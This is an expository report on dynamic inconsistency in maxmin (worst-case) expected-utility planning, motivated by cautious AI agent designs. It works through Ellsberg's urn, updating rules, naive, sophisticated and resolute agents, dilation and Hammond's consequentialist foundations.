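# Dynamic inconsistency in worst-case planning by cautious AI agents

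## Planning with a set of models instead of one

A worst-case planner chooses under uncertainty by keeping several models of the world, scoring each available plan under every model, and taking the plan whose lowest score is highest. Such planners are prone to dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent settles on a plan, learns something the plan already accounted for, and then prefers to do something else, although its goals have not changed. This matters for artificial intelligence because some designs for cautious AI agents depend on pessimism for their safety, and an argument that a plan is safe is of little use if the agent drops the plan halfway through. The theory is older than those designs and comes mostly from economics and statistics.

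### One model, and reasons to distrust it

In the standard theory of choice the agent has one model, meaning a probability distribution over what will happen, given what the agent does. Economists call it a prior. The agent also has a utility function, which attaches a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. To score a plan, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. Write $s$ for a way the world might turn out, $f(s)$ for what plan $f$ yields in that case, $u$ for the utility function and $p$ for the model. The expected utility of $f$ is then

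$$EU_p(f)=\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

and the agent takes the plan with the highest total. Suppose a traveller can cross a bay by ferry or go round it by train, and cares only about arriving on time (utility 1) or late (utility 0). If her model gives the ferry a 0.69 chance of being on time and the train 0.6, she takes the ferry.

Everything here depends on $p$, which may deserve little trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of estimating the probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone might choose 0.75, but it is hard to see what evidence could favour that over 0.7497 or 0.75001.

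A single probability can be falsely precise, but the larger problem is probably that it leaves out how much evidence lies behind it. A probability of one half may come from ten thousand coin tosses or from knowing nothing, and an agent that maximises expected utility will bet the same amount on it either way. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg called this missing quality ambiguity and tied it to the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of a person's information. In the later literature and in this report, ambiguity means uncertainty that the agent does not express as a single probability.

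An agent unsure which of several models is right could instead weight each one and average them, but this produces a single distribution, which the agent will then rely on as fully as on any other. Ellsberg granted that people can often form such a composite estimate, but argued that they can still ask how far to trust it, and that the answer may reasonably affect what they do.

A designer can instead give the agent a set of models. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) discusses one way to build such a set, which comes from the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's work on robust control. The designer starts with a reference model and includes every model within a fixed distance of it, measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A typical user of this method is a central bank that has to set interest rates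 without knowing which model of the economy is true.

### Scoring a plan by its worst model

Given a set of models, the agent still needs a rule for choosing. The one at issue here is maxmin expected utility, which ranks each plan by its lowest expected utility over the set. If $C$ is the set of models, the value of plan $f$ is

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}\;\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

and the agent takes the plan with the largest $V$. An agent that chooses in this way is a worst-case planner. It can help to imagine an opponent, conventionally called Nature, who looks at the plan and then picks whichever model in $C$ makes it do worst. When $C$ contains a single model, Nature has nothing to pick and the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

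Ellsberg's own example illustrates the rule. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. The probability of red is $1/3$. If $\lambda$ is the probability of black, yellow has probability $2/3-\lambda$, and the agent knows only that $\lambda$ lies between 0 and $2/3$. So the set of models contains every distribution of the form $(1/3,\ \lambda,\ 2/3-\lambda)$.

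Four bets offer the same prize. Winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, so the expected utility of a bet is the probability of winning it.

| Bet | Expected utility under the model with $\lambda$ | Model that Nature picks | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $1/3$ | any | $1/3$ |
| Black | $\lambda$ | $\lambda=0$ (no black balls) | $0$ |
| Red or yellow | $1-\lambda$ | $\lambda=2/3$ (no yellow balls) | $1/3$ |
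| Black or yellow | $2/3$ | any | $2/3$ |

The worst-case planner prefers a bet on red to a bet on black because its worst-case chance of winning is $1/3$ with red and 0 with black. It also prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", because the worst-case chances are $2/3$ and $1/3$ respectively.

No single model yields both choices. If an agent with one model strictly prefers betting on red to betting on black, it must consider red more probable, so $p_R>p_B$. Adding the probability of yellow to both sides gives $p_R+p_Y>p_B+p_Y$, so the agent must also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". This holds for any prize, as long as winning is better than losing. The worst-case planner can make both choices because it uses different models to score different bets. It values a bet on black as though the urn held no black balls, and a bet on "red or yellow" as though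 it held no yellow balls.

A less pessimistic agent can make the same choices. Epstein and Schneider use a version of the urn in which the uncertain probability $\lambda$ runs only from $1/6$ to $1/2$. Black is then worth $1/6$ and "red or yellow" is worth $1/2$, while the other two bets keep their values. The agent makes these choices whenever the set includes one model with $\lambda$ below $1/3$ and another with $\lambda$ above it.

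A worst-case planner in this sense takes the worst model, rather than the worst outcome, and weighs outcomes by that model's probabilities. This lets it use the one solid fact it has, that a third of the balls are red. An agent that looked only at the worst possible outcome would be indifferent among the four bets, as Ellsberg noted, because all of them can lose.

This structure can arise wherever there is good evidence on one point but none on another. *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill, 2020) describes an investor in a young company whose only drug is in trials. She has good evidence of a one-third chance that the drug performs at the regular level, but no evidence about how the remaining two-thirds divides between good and bad performance.

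Ellsberg reported that people very often choose as the worst-case planner does, red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. His evidence was informal and came from putting the bets to colleagues and seminar audiences. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu were among those who did not choose this way, or said that they would not. Many of the rest kept to their choices after he showed them the conflict with the axioms of Leonard Savage, the statistician who had given the one-model theory its standard foundation. Savage also kept to his, at least when Ellsberg last tested him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the pattern as robust though far from universal, and cites some experiments that found it less common than its reputation suggests. It also describes a rival explanation from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, that people may suspect whoever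 offers a bet of having rigged it. A model with precise probabilities can accommodate that suspicion. The psychology matters less for the design of artificial agents, because a worst-case planner with this set of models will choose this way whatever people do.

Ellsberg found that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, without actually expecting the worst. He did not think that people are full worst-case planners. Maxmin expected utility is stricter than the behaviour he described, and simpler to analyse.

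### What the rule gives up

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1989, worked out exactly which conditions an agent's preferences must meet for the formula above to represent them with some utility function and some set of models. Most of these conditions also appear in the one-model theory. The agent can rank any two options, its rankings are transitive and have no sudden jumps, and it never prefers an option that does worse in every case. The two theories differ on a condition called independence.

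Suppose the agent prefers $f$ to $g$, and both are mixed with the same third option $h$, say by tossing a coin to decide whether the agent gets the original option or $h$. Full independence requires the agent to prefer the mixture with $f$ to the mixture with $g$, whatever $h$ is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when $h$ pays the same in every case, and call the weaker condition certainty-independence.

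The urn shows why they had to weaken it. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 to the worst-case planner, so it is indifferent between them. Now dilute each, half and half, with a bet on black. The first becomes a bet on black again, still worth 0. The second becomes an even mixture of black and yellow, whose expected utility is

$$\tfrac12\lambda+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac23-\lambda\right)=\tfrac13$$

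under every model. The indifference has gone, because black and yellow hedge each other: whatever composition of the urn hurts one helps the other. A constant payment cannot hedge anything. It adds the same amount to an option's score under every model, moves the minimum by that amount, and leaves the ranking alone.

Gilboa and Schmeidler replace what they removed with uncertainty aversion, under which an agent indifferent between two options never ranks a mixture of them below either one. An agent satisfies all the axioms exactly when it behaves as a worst-case planner with some closed and convex set of models (a convex set contains every average of its members). Unless the agent is indifferent among all options, its choices determine that set uniquely. The same mathematics provides a foundation for the statistician Abraham Wald's earlier recommendation to guard against the worst case when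 the experimenter has no prior distribution.

### Plans that unfold over time

So far the agent has made only one choice. The choices in the urn example violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two options pay the same amount when yellow is drawn, that amount should not affect the choice between them. The usual defence of the principle is to consider what the agent would choose if it knew the ball was not yellow. This implicitly adds a second stage, in which the agent chooses after learning something about the ball, so discussing it requires some vocabulary for planning in stages.

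A decision tree lays out a problem in stages, branching wherever chance settles something or the agent makes a choice. The history at a point is everything that has happened on the way there, and a plan names a choice for every decision point the agent might reach. Suppose the traveller now hears a sea forecast in the morning before she sets out. In her model, the forecast is calm with probability 0.7. The ferry is on time with probability 0.9 after a calm forecast and 0.2 after a rough one, while the train is on time with probability 0.6 after either. Her best plan is to take the ferry if the forecast is calm and the train if it is rough, which gets her there on time with probability $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.6=0.81$.

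When news arrives, an agent with one model revises it by Bayes' rule. After learning that $E$ has happened, the new probability of $X$ is

$$p(X\mid E)=\frac{p(X\text{ and }E)}{p(E)}.$$

An agent with a set of models can apply the rule separately to every model that gave $E$ positive probability, and keep all the results. This is prior-by-prior updating, which Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call full Bayesian updating. The traveller might also have a second model, in which a calm forecast has probability 0.5 and a calm forecast followed by a punctual ferry has probability 0.4. After a calm forecast, the probability of a punctual ferry is then 0.9 under her first model and 0.8 under her second. As a worst-case planner, she would score the ferry at 0.8.

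The debate is about two conditions on choices of this kind, dynamic consistency and consequentialism. An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best in advance still seems best to it at every later point the plan reaches. An agent is consequentialist if its choice at any point depends only on what can still happen, not on branches already ruled out. This use of the term is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name. The traveller is dynamically consistent if, having planned to take the ferry after a calm forecast, she still wants to take it when she hears one. She is consequentialist if her choice at that moment would be the same whatever she had arranged to do in rough weather.

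Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, give three practical reasons for economists to want dynamic consistency. It protects against sets of bets that guarantee a loss, it ensures that information has positive value, and it lets one find the best plan by starting from the last decision and working backwards.

Plans can also fail for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. An agent may abandon a plan because its tastes change or because it is impatient. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a consumer who weights future satisfactions by their distance from the present, and deliberately left out risk and uncertainty. Suppose the weights are 1 for this year, $1/2$ for next year and $1/3$ for the year after. The consumer initially prefers 16 units of utility in two years (worth 5.33 now) to 10 units in one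 year (worth 5). A year later, the 10 units are immediate and worth 10, while the 16 are a year away and worth 8, so the consumer takes the 10 despite having learned nothing new. Strotz proved that, in his setting, such reversals disappear only if the weights shrink by the same proportion every year. To isolate the effect of ambiguity, one can hold the utility function fixed, as Hill does, and have every payoff arrive at the end, so that discounting does not affect the choice.

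With those causes out of the way, an agent that has one model and revises it by Bayes' rule never goes back on its plan. Take two plans, $f$ and $g$, that differ only in what the agent does if $E$ happens. The law of total expectation splits the value of $f$ into the part earned if $E$ happens and the part earned if it does not:

$$EU_p(f)=p(E)\,EU_p(f\mid E)+p(\text{not }E)\,EU_p(f\mid \text{not }E).$$

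The same holds for $g$, and the last term is identical for both plans, so subtraction removes it:

$$EU_p(f)-EU_p(g)=p(E)\,\big[EU_p(f\mid E)-EU_p(g\mid E)\big].$$

As long as $p(E)$ is positive, the two sides have the same sign, so whichever plan looked better beforehand still looks better once $E$ has happened. For the traveller, the plan that uses the forecast beats always taking the train by $0.81-0.60=0.21$, which is 0.7 times the ferry's advantage of 0.3 after a calm forecast. If another course looked better after $E$, she could have improved her plan by including that course from the start, which contradicts the assumption that her plan was the best. The same argument applies to every later piece of news. Choosing this way also satisfies consequentialism, since the scores given $E$ involve only what can still happen.

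Epstein and Schneider state as a known result that agents who maximise expected utility at every point are dynamically consistent if and only if they update by Bayes' rule. Hanany and Klibanoff consider this the main justification for using the rule.

The subtraction works because the planner scores both plans with the same $p$. Their off-path value, meaning what they would have earned had $E$ not happened, is then the same on both sides and cancels. A worst-case planner may score two plans with different models, as it did with the bets on black and on "red or yellow", so the off-path values need not cancel.

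## How a worst-case planner comes to abandon its own plan

Suppose someone draws a ball from the urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones and, before the agent bets, announces only whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, the agent receives 1 without betting. If it is not, the agent bets on red or black, and receives 1 if it picks the right colour and 0 otherwise. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) and *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) both cover versions of this problem.

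The agent knows the arrangement beforehand and can compare its plans. The black plan is to bet on black if the ball is not yellow, which is the old bet on "black or yellow" spread over two stages. The red plan is likewise the old bet on "red or yellow". The worst-case value is still $2/3$ for the black plan and $1/3$ for the red plan, so the agent chooses the black plan.

Now the announcement comes, and the ball is not yellow. Under the model in which black has probability $\lambda$, this news had probability $1/3+\lambda$. Prior-by-prior updating therefore gives

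$$p(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+\lambda},\qquad p(\text{black}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{\lambda}{1/3+\lambda}.$$

As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to $2/3$, the probability of red falls from 1 to $1/3$ and the probability of black rises from 0 to $2/3$. In the worst case, a bet on red now wins with probability $1/3$ and a bet on black with probability 0. The agent therefore bets on red, although it has neither added nor dropped a model.

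### Why the worst model changes

The reversal happens because the worst model for the whole plan is not the worst model for the part of the plan that remains. The value of the black plan under a given $\lambda$ has two parts, one from yellow and one from the bet:

$$\underbrace{\left(\tfrac23-\lambda\right)\times 1}_{\text{ball is yellow}}\;+\;\underbrace{\left(\tfrac13+\lambda\right)\times\frac{\lambda}{1/3+\lambda}}_{\text{ball is not yellow}}\;=\;\tfrac23 .$$

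The agent's bet pays on either black or yellow. An urn with no black balls never pays on black, but it holds 60 yellow balls, which also pay. In advance, the two effects cancel exactly, so every possible urn gives the same expected payoff. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the payment for yellow can no longer make up for a lack of black balls. The worst case is then the urn with no black balls, where the bet is worth nothing.

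Whether the agent abandons its plan therefore depends on the payment for yellow, $x$, which is between 0 and 1. In advance, the black plan is worth $2x/3$ and the red plan $1/3$, so the agent plans to bet on black only if $x$ is above $1/2$. After learning "not yellow", it bets on red whatever $x$ is. If yellow pays nothing, for example, the agent plans to bet on red and does so.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that no updating rule can prevent this while the agent remains consequentialist. A consequentialist agent's preference between red and black after "not yellow" cannot depend on what yellow would have paid. Yet in advance the agent plans to bet on red when yellow pays 0 and on black when yellow pays 1. Whichever colour it prefers after the announcement, it will abandon one of those plans. The argument does not depend on minimums or sets of models, so it applies to any agent that makes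 Ellsberg's choices.

The agent can make the reversal less severe by tossing a fair coin after "not yellow" to decide which colour to bet on. This gives it a $1/2$ chance of winning whether the ball is red or black, and any other mixture of the two bets gives it a lower chance in the worst case. In advance, the plan to toss the coin is worth $5/6-\lambda/2$ under a given $\lambda$, which is $1/2$ at its lowest.

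| | Black | Red | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value in advance | $2/3$ | $1/3$ | $1/2$ |
| Worst-case value after "not yellow" | $0$ | $1/3$ | $1/2$ |

An agent that can toss a coin to choose its bet still abandons the plan to bet on black, but it switches to the coin toss rather than to red. The toss also has to be binding, because if the coin comes up "black", the agent again faces a bet that it values at 0 and would rather toss again.

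### Naive agents

How much the agent loses from the reversal depends on how it deals with it. A naive agent ignores its future change of mind, which lets other people profit. Suppose it holds a red ticket, which pays 1 if the ball is red or yellow. For a fee of 0.1, a dealer offers to exchange it for a black ticket, which pays 1 if the ball is black or yellow. The agent values the black ticket at $2/3$ and the red one at $1/3$, so it accepts. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the dealer offers the red ticket back for another 0.1. The agent now values the black ticket at 0 and the red one at $1/3$, so it accepts again.

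| Ball | Keeping the red ticket | Trading with the dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $1$ | $0.8$ |
| Black | $0$ | $-0.2$ |
| Yellow | $1$ | $0.9$ |

The agent ends up worse off whichever ball comes out, and the dealer did not need to know what was in the urn. Each fee could be anything below $1/3$, so the dealer could take almost $2/3$ when the ball is not yellow and almost $1/3$ when it is. An agent that has one model and updates it by Bayes' rule would refuse the second trade.

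In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's version, the agent pays only one fee. It can take the bet on "red or yellow" for free, or pay a small fee to enter the two-stage problem, where it plans to bet on black. It pays the fee, then changes its mind and bets on red, so it has paid for a bet it could have had for free. Siniscalchi defends ambiguity-averse choice against their other criticisms in *Two out of three ain't bad*, but agrees with them that naive behaviour is not rational.

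### Sophisticated agents

A sophisticated agent foresees what it will do later and, at each point, chooses the best plan among those that it will actually follow. Siniscalchi calls this consistent planning and takes the idea from Strotz's work on changing tastes. In the urn problem, the agent knows that it will bet on red after "not yellow", so it values the whole problem at $1/3$. If it could bind itself to bet on black, for instance by leaving instructions with someone who will carry them out, the problem would be worth $2/3$, so it will pay up to $1/3$ to bind itself. If it expects to have a coin, it foresees a toss worth $1/2$ rather than a bet on red, and will pay only up to $1/6$.

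The agent may also avoid the bet altogether. In Siniscalchi's version, it can start by choosing a safe option that pays $1/2$ if the ball is red or black and 1 if it is yellow. This option is worth $1/2$ in the worst case, the same as the coin toss. The agent takes it, although the decision problem it turns down contains the plan it likes best.

Economists have often described such an agent as several selves, one for each moment, playing a game against one another. Siniscalchi shows that this is unnecessary, because sophistication is visible in how an agent ranks whole decision problems before any of them begins. A sophisticated agent knows it would later choose red over black, so it is indifferent between having that choice and being able to bet only on red. But it would prefer being able to bet only on black, so removing the option to bet on red improves the problem for it.

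The agent can also bind itself by staying ignorant. Suppose it can choose whether to hear the announcement before betting, on the same terms either way. Without the announcement, it bets on "black or yellow", worth $2/3$, and sticks with that bet. If it hears the announcement, it ends up with the red plan, worth $1/3$. So it would pay up to $1/3$ to avoid free information. This never makes sense for an agent with one model, because free information is then worth acquiring before a final decision. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) traces this result to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good.

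In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that such an agent is paying for commitment. Hearing the announcement changes both what the agent knows and which preferences it will act on, and only the change in preferences does harm. An agent that can commit to any plan never loses by receiving information, because it can always commit to doing what it would have done without it.

He gives a variant in which the information is useful. One bet wins on red or yellow, the other wins only on black, and the agent has to choose between them even if the ball is yellow. Without the announcement, the best it can do is bet on red or yellow, which is worth $1/3$. If it hears the announcement and can commit to a plan in advance, it can bet on black when the ball is not yellow and take the other bet when it is. It then wins on black or yellow, which is worth $2/3$. If it hears the announcement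 but cannot commit, it bets on red or yellow in both cases, which is worth $1/3$, so it gains nothing from the information.

*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* gives a more striking example. The agent must say which of two states, $\alpha$ or $\beta$, is true, and wins 1 if it is right. Before answering, it sees a signal, which is also $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Its set of models contains two extremes and everything between them. When Siniscalchi's error parameter is 0.01, the extremes are as follows.

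| State and signal | Model $P$ | Model $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| State $\alpha$, signal $\alpha$ | $0.98$ | $0$ |
| State $\beta$, signal $\beta$ | $0$ | $0.98$ |
| State $\alpha$, signal $\beta$ | $0.01$ | $0.01$ |
| State $\beta$, signal $\alpha$ | $0.01$ | $0.01$ |

The signal is right 98 per cent of the time under every model, so a plan to follow it is worth 0.98. Suppose the signal is $\alpha$. Under $Q$ this signal occurs only by mistake, so the state must be $\beta$, and naming $\alpha$ is worth 0. The worst model for naming $\beta$ is $P$, which still gives $\beta$ a probability of $0.01/0.99$, or slightly more than 0.01. The agent therefore names $\beta$. By the same reasoning it names $\alpha$ when the signal is $\beta$, so it always bets against a signal that it considers 98 per cent reliable.

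A sophisticated agent that foresees this values the signal very little. Either guess is worth 0.01 without the signal, and the agent's contrary behaviour after seeing it is worth 0.02. The agent would still choose to see the signal, but the ability to bind itself to its plan would be worth another 0.96. It abandons the plan partly because prior-by-prior updating keeps every model that assigned the observed signal a positive probability. The agent had only a one in a hundred chance of seeing $\alpha$ under $Q$, yet $Q$ determines what it does next.

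### Resolute agents

A resolute agent bets on black because that was its plan. By the standard it used when planning, it gets the full $2/3$, and it has no reason to pay for commitment or avoid information. But when it places the bet, its own worst-case calculation gives black 0 and red $1/3$, and it would still refuse an offer to switch to red. It cannot work out what to do from its current set of models and the available bets alone, so it has to remember the plan or the whole problem the plan came from.

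The resolute agent's choice therefore depends on outcomes it has already ruled out. Even after learning that the ball is not yellow, it bets on black if yellow would have paid 1 and on red if yellow would have paid nothing.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein turn this into a problem about sunk costs. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless the agent first spends a sum $S$, after which it pays 1. If the agent spends nothing, its best plan is to bet on red, worth $1/3$. If it spends $S$, its best plan is to bet on black, worth $2/3-S$. So it spends $S$ and bets on black if $S$ is below $1/3$, and otherwise spends nothing and bets on red. When the ball turns out not to be yellow, the available bets are the same whether or not the agent spent the money. A resolute agent still bets on black if it spent the money and on red if it didn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this irrational, but defenders of resolute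 choice disagree.

### When learning makes everything less precise

Before the announcement, every model in the set gives red a probability of $1/3$. After "not yellow", the probability may be anything from $1/3$ to 1, so the agent knows less about red than it did before. After "yellow", it knows that the ball is not red. In other problems, the agent's probabilities become less precise whatever it learns, which is called dilation. In a 1993 paper, Wasserman and Seidenfeld worked out which sets of models are prone to it.

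A simple example comes from the statistician Peter Walley, and Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, use it to introduce the problem. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way at all. The two tosses might always match, or never match, or anything in between. Let $a$ be the probability that the second toss is heads if the first is heads, and $b$ the probability that it is heads if the first is tails. The second toss is fair overall, so

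$$\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12 b=\tfrac12,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad b=1-a.$$

The agent knows nothing about $a$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Before the first toss, it gives heads on the second toss a probability of exactly $1/2$. If the first toss is heads, this probability becomes $a$, and if it is tails, it becomes $1-a$. Either way, it can now be anything from 0 to 1. Heads on the first toss is evidence for heads on the second under some of the agent's models and evidence against it under others, so the models give different probabilities once the agent sees the first toss. If the agent knew that the tosses were independent, $a$ would be $1/2$ and there would be no dilation.

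Dilation makes a naive worst-case planner easier to exploit. Suppose the agent can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the second toss is heads. Before the first toss, the agent values the ticket at 0.5, so it will pay 0.4 for it. After the first toss, whatever the result, the agent values the ticket at 0 and will sell it for 0.05, for a certain loss of 0.35. In the urn problem, the dealer could offer the second trade only if the ball was not yellow, but here the dealer can offer it after either result.

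The philosopher Roger White considers dilation a sign that something is wrong with sets of models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument relies on the reflection principle, which holds that a person's present opinion should match what they expect their later opinion to be. If an agent knows that its probability for heads will soon become the whole range from 0 to 1 whatever it learns, its probability should already be that range. One reply is that each model in the set obeys the principle individually. Another is that the two possible states of opinion after the toss differ, even though they give the same range for heads. In Walley's example, a model that makes heads likely after one result makes it unlikely after the other. These replies may well answer White's objection to sets of models as a description of belief, but they do not help a worst-case planner,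 because it acts on the lowest number in the range, which is 0 after either result.

Dilation also occurs outside contrived coin examples. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) reports that it appears asymptotically, as the amount of data grows, in certain models from robust Bayesian statistics.

Dilation and dynamic inconsistency can each occur without the other. The urn produces a reversal without full dilation, since the answer "yellow" leaves nothing uncertain. *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* (Beissner and Zierhut, 2022) studies agents that can have dilation without inconsistency. These agents follow the economist Truman Bewley's rule of preferring one plan to another only if it has higher expected utility under every model in the set. If two plans differ only after some piece of news, they have equal value under each model when that news doesn't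 arrive, so a plan that is better under every model before the news is still better under every model after it. Prior-by-prior updating therefore keeps these agents dynamically consistent, even when it makes their probabilities less precise.

This suggests that the worst-case planner's reversals come from taking a minimum over the set, not from having a set. Bewley's rule, however, leaves many pairs of plans unranked. Beissner and Zierhut note that, without some further assumption, agents who follow the rule may switch back and forth between plans they cannot compare.

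### When does Nature choose?

Grünwald and Halpern explain the worst-case planner's reversals by asking when Nature picks the model. In their main example, an agent has to predict whether a quantity $Y$ is 0 or 1, and loses 1 if it is wrong. It knows that $Y$ is 1 with probability $2/3$. Before predicting, it observes $X$, but it has no idea how $X$ and $Y$ are related. In advance, the best rule is to predict 1 whatever $X$ is, with an expected loss of $1/3$. Once the agent has observed $X$, the probability that $Y$ is 1 could be anything, so the best worst-case choice is to toss a fair coin, with an expected loss of $1/2$. The agent knows beforehand that it will switch to the coin toss whatever value of $X$ it sees.

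They describe this as a game between the agent and a bookie, who plays the part of Nature. In one version, the bookie has to pick a model before anyone observes $X$. The agent's best strategy, both before and after the observation, is then the rule it would choose in advance. In the other version, the bookie picks a model after both players have seen $X$, and the best strategy, again both before and after the observation, is the one that comes from updating every model. Neither game contains an inconsistency, but an agent that plans as if it were playing the first and then acts as if it were playing the second will contradict itself.

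In the second game the agent can be worse off for having the chance to learn $X$, because the bookie learns it too and may make better use of it. Likewise, the black plan for the urn guarantees $2/3$ if Nature has to fix the contents before the draw. If Nature can choose them after the announcement, it will include no black balls, and betting on black is a bad idea. A physical urn's contents are already fixed when someone draws the ball, so the first game seems to describe it better. But Grünwald and Halpern point out that most agents do not face a real bookie. They prepare for the worst because they know only that the true model is somewhere in the set, and they still have to decide which kind of worst case to prepare for.

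In the prediction task the best advance rule ignores $X$, and Grünwald and Halpern give a general condition under which this happens. Some rule that ignores $X$ is among the best in advance if, for every distribution for $Y$ that the set allows, the set includes a model with that distribution in which $X$ and $Y$ are independent. The bookie can then always choose a model in which $X$ carries no information about $Y$, so using $X$ cannot improve the agent's worst case.

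Grünwald and Halpern also give an argument for ignoring $X$ that doesn't involve bookies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain. They extend this idea to sets of models and show that prior-by-prior updating can fail to be calibrated. In Walley's example, the agent's range for the probability of heads on the second toss is 0 to 1, however the first toss lands. Since the agent always holds this range, calibration depends on the probability of heads over all occasions, which is $1/2$. An agent that ignored the first toss would have given that probability every time.

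Ignoring the information is not always best either, as their version of the Monty Hall problem shows. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the other two hide goats. The agent picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat, and the agent may then switch to the other closed door. The agent does not know how the host chooses between doors 2 and 3 when the car is behind door 1. In advance, the best plan is always to switch, which wins the car with probability $2/3$ however the host chooses.

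Grünwald and Halpern then add a small penalty for switching. Always switching is still the best plan in advance. An agent that ignored which door the host had opened would stay with door 1, since all three doors would seem equally good and staying avoids the penalty. It would win with probability $1/3$. An agent that updated every model would conclude that the car is behind door 1 with a probability between 0 and $1/2$, and its worst-case calculation would lead it to switch slightly less than half the time. It would win with probability just under $1/2$. Both agents would do worse than if they had always switched.

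## Whether rationality requires a worst-case planner to keep its plans

An agent that is dynamically consistent and consequentialist whatever it might learn must obey Savage's sure-thing principle. A worst-case planner betting on the urn violates that principle, so it cannot meet all of these conditions, and there is no agreement on which it should give up. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concluded in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that Ellsberg's choices are irrational because over time they lead to behaviour most economists would find absurd. Several economists published replies the same year.

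### From two requirements to the sure-thing principle

Let $E$ be something the agent may learn, such as "the ball is not yellow". Write $f_Eh$ for the plan that yields whatever $f$ yields if $E$ happens and whatever $h$ yields if it does not. The plans $f_Eh$ and $g_Eh$ then differ only if $E$ happens. The argument needs these premises:

1. The agent judges a plan only by what it yields in each possible case, not by how many stages it has or when the news arrives. Economists call this reduction.
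2. The agent is dynamically consistent. It prefers $f_Eh$ to $g_Eh$ in advance exactly when it prefers $f$ to $g$ after learning $E$.
3. The agent is consequentialist. After it learns $E$, its preference between $f$ and $g$ does not depend on $h$.

Now replace $h$ with some other payoff $h'$. Writing $\succ$ for "is preferred to", the premises give

$$f_Eh\succ g_Eh\iff \underbrace{f\succ g}_{\text{after }E,\text{ having missed }h}\iff \underbrace{f\succ g}_{\text{after }E,\text{ having missed }h'}\iff f_Eh'\succ g_Eh'.$$

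Dynamic consistency justifies the first and last links in the chain, and consequentialism justifies the middle one. Connecting the two ends gives the sure-thing principle, that a payoff common to both options should not affect the choice between them. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, point out that the full principle follows only if the two requirements hold for every way of dividing up the possibilities. Siniscalchi calls the result a folk theorem because versions of it were well known long before the 2009 debate.

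In the urn example, let $f$ be a bet on red and $g$ a bet on black. Let $h$ pay nothing if the ball is yellow, and let $h'$ pay 1 if it is yellow. When yellow pays nothing, the worst-case planner prefers red in advance. The first link implies that it should also prefer red after learning that the ball is not yellow. The middle link implies that it should still prefer red then if yellow would have paid 1. The last link implies that it should therefore plan to bet on red in that problem too, but it plans to bet on black.

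Which link breaks depends on how the planner handles news. Prior-by-prior updating breaks the last link, because the planner wants to bet on red after "not yellow" in both problems but had planned to bet on black in one of them. A resolute planner breaks the middle link, because its bet depends on what yellow would have paid. An updating rule that always favoured black after "not yellow" would break the first link.

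### Keeping both requirements

The economist Peter Hammond accepts an argument of this kind and concludes that the agent should maximise expected utility. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Hammond 1988) considers all finite decision trees, which may contain choices, chance events with known probabilities, and events without given probabilities. Hammond requires an agent to behave in the remaining part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole problem. He also requires that the results an agent may end up with depend only on the results available in the tree, not on the tree's shape. He calls this second requirement consequentialism, using the word more broadly than is usual in the literature on ambiguity.

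He shows that these requirements imply the independence condition for known probabilities and a form of the sure-thing principle for unknown ones. If behaviour also varies continuously with the known probabilities, the agent must maximise expected utility. Under some further assumptions, it must also have subjective probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule.

Hammond's requirements rule out both sophisticated and resolute worst-case planners, as the urn shows when the choice is set up as two trees with the same two available results. In the first tree, the agent chooses between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" before it hears anything. In the second, it first hears whether the ball is yellow, and chooses between black and red if it is not. A sophisticated planner ends up with "black or yellow" in the first tree and "red or yellow" in the second, so the shape of the tree changes what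 it gets. A resolute planner ends up with "black or yellow" in both, but after hearing "not yellow" it makes a bet that it would refuse if that choice were the whole problem.

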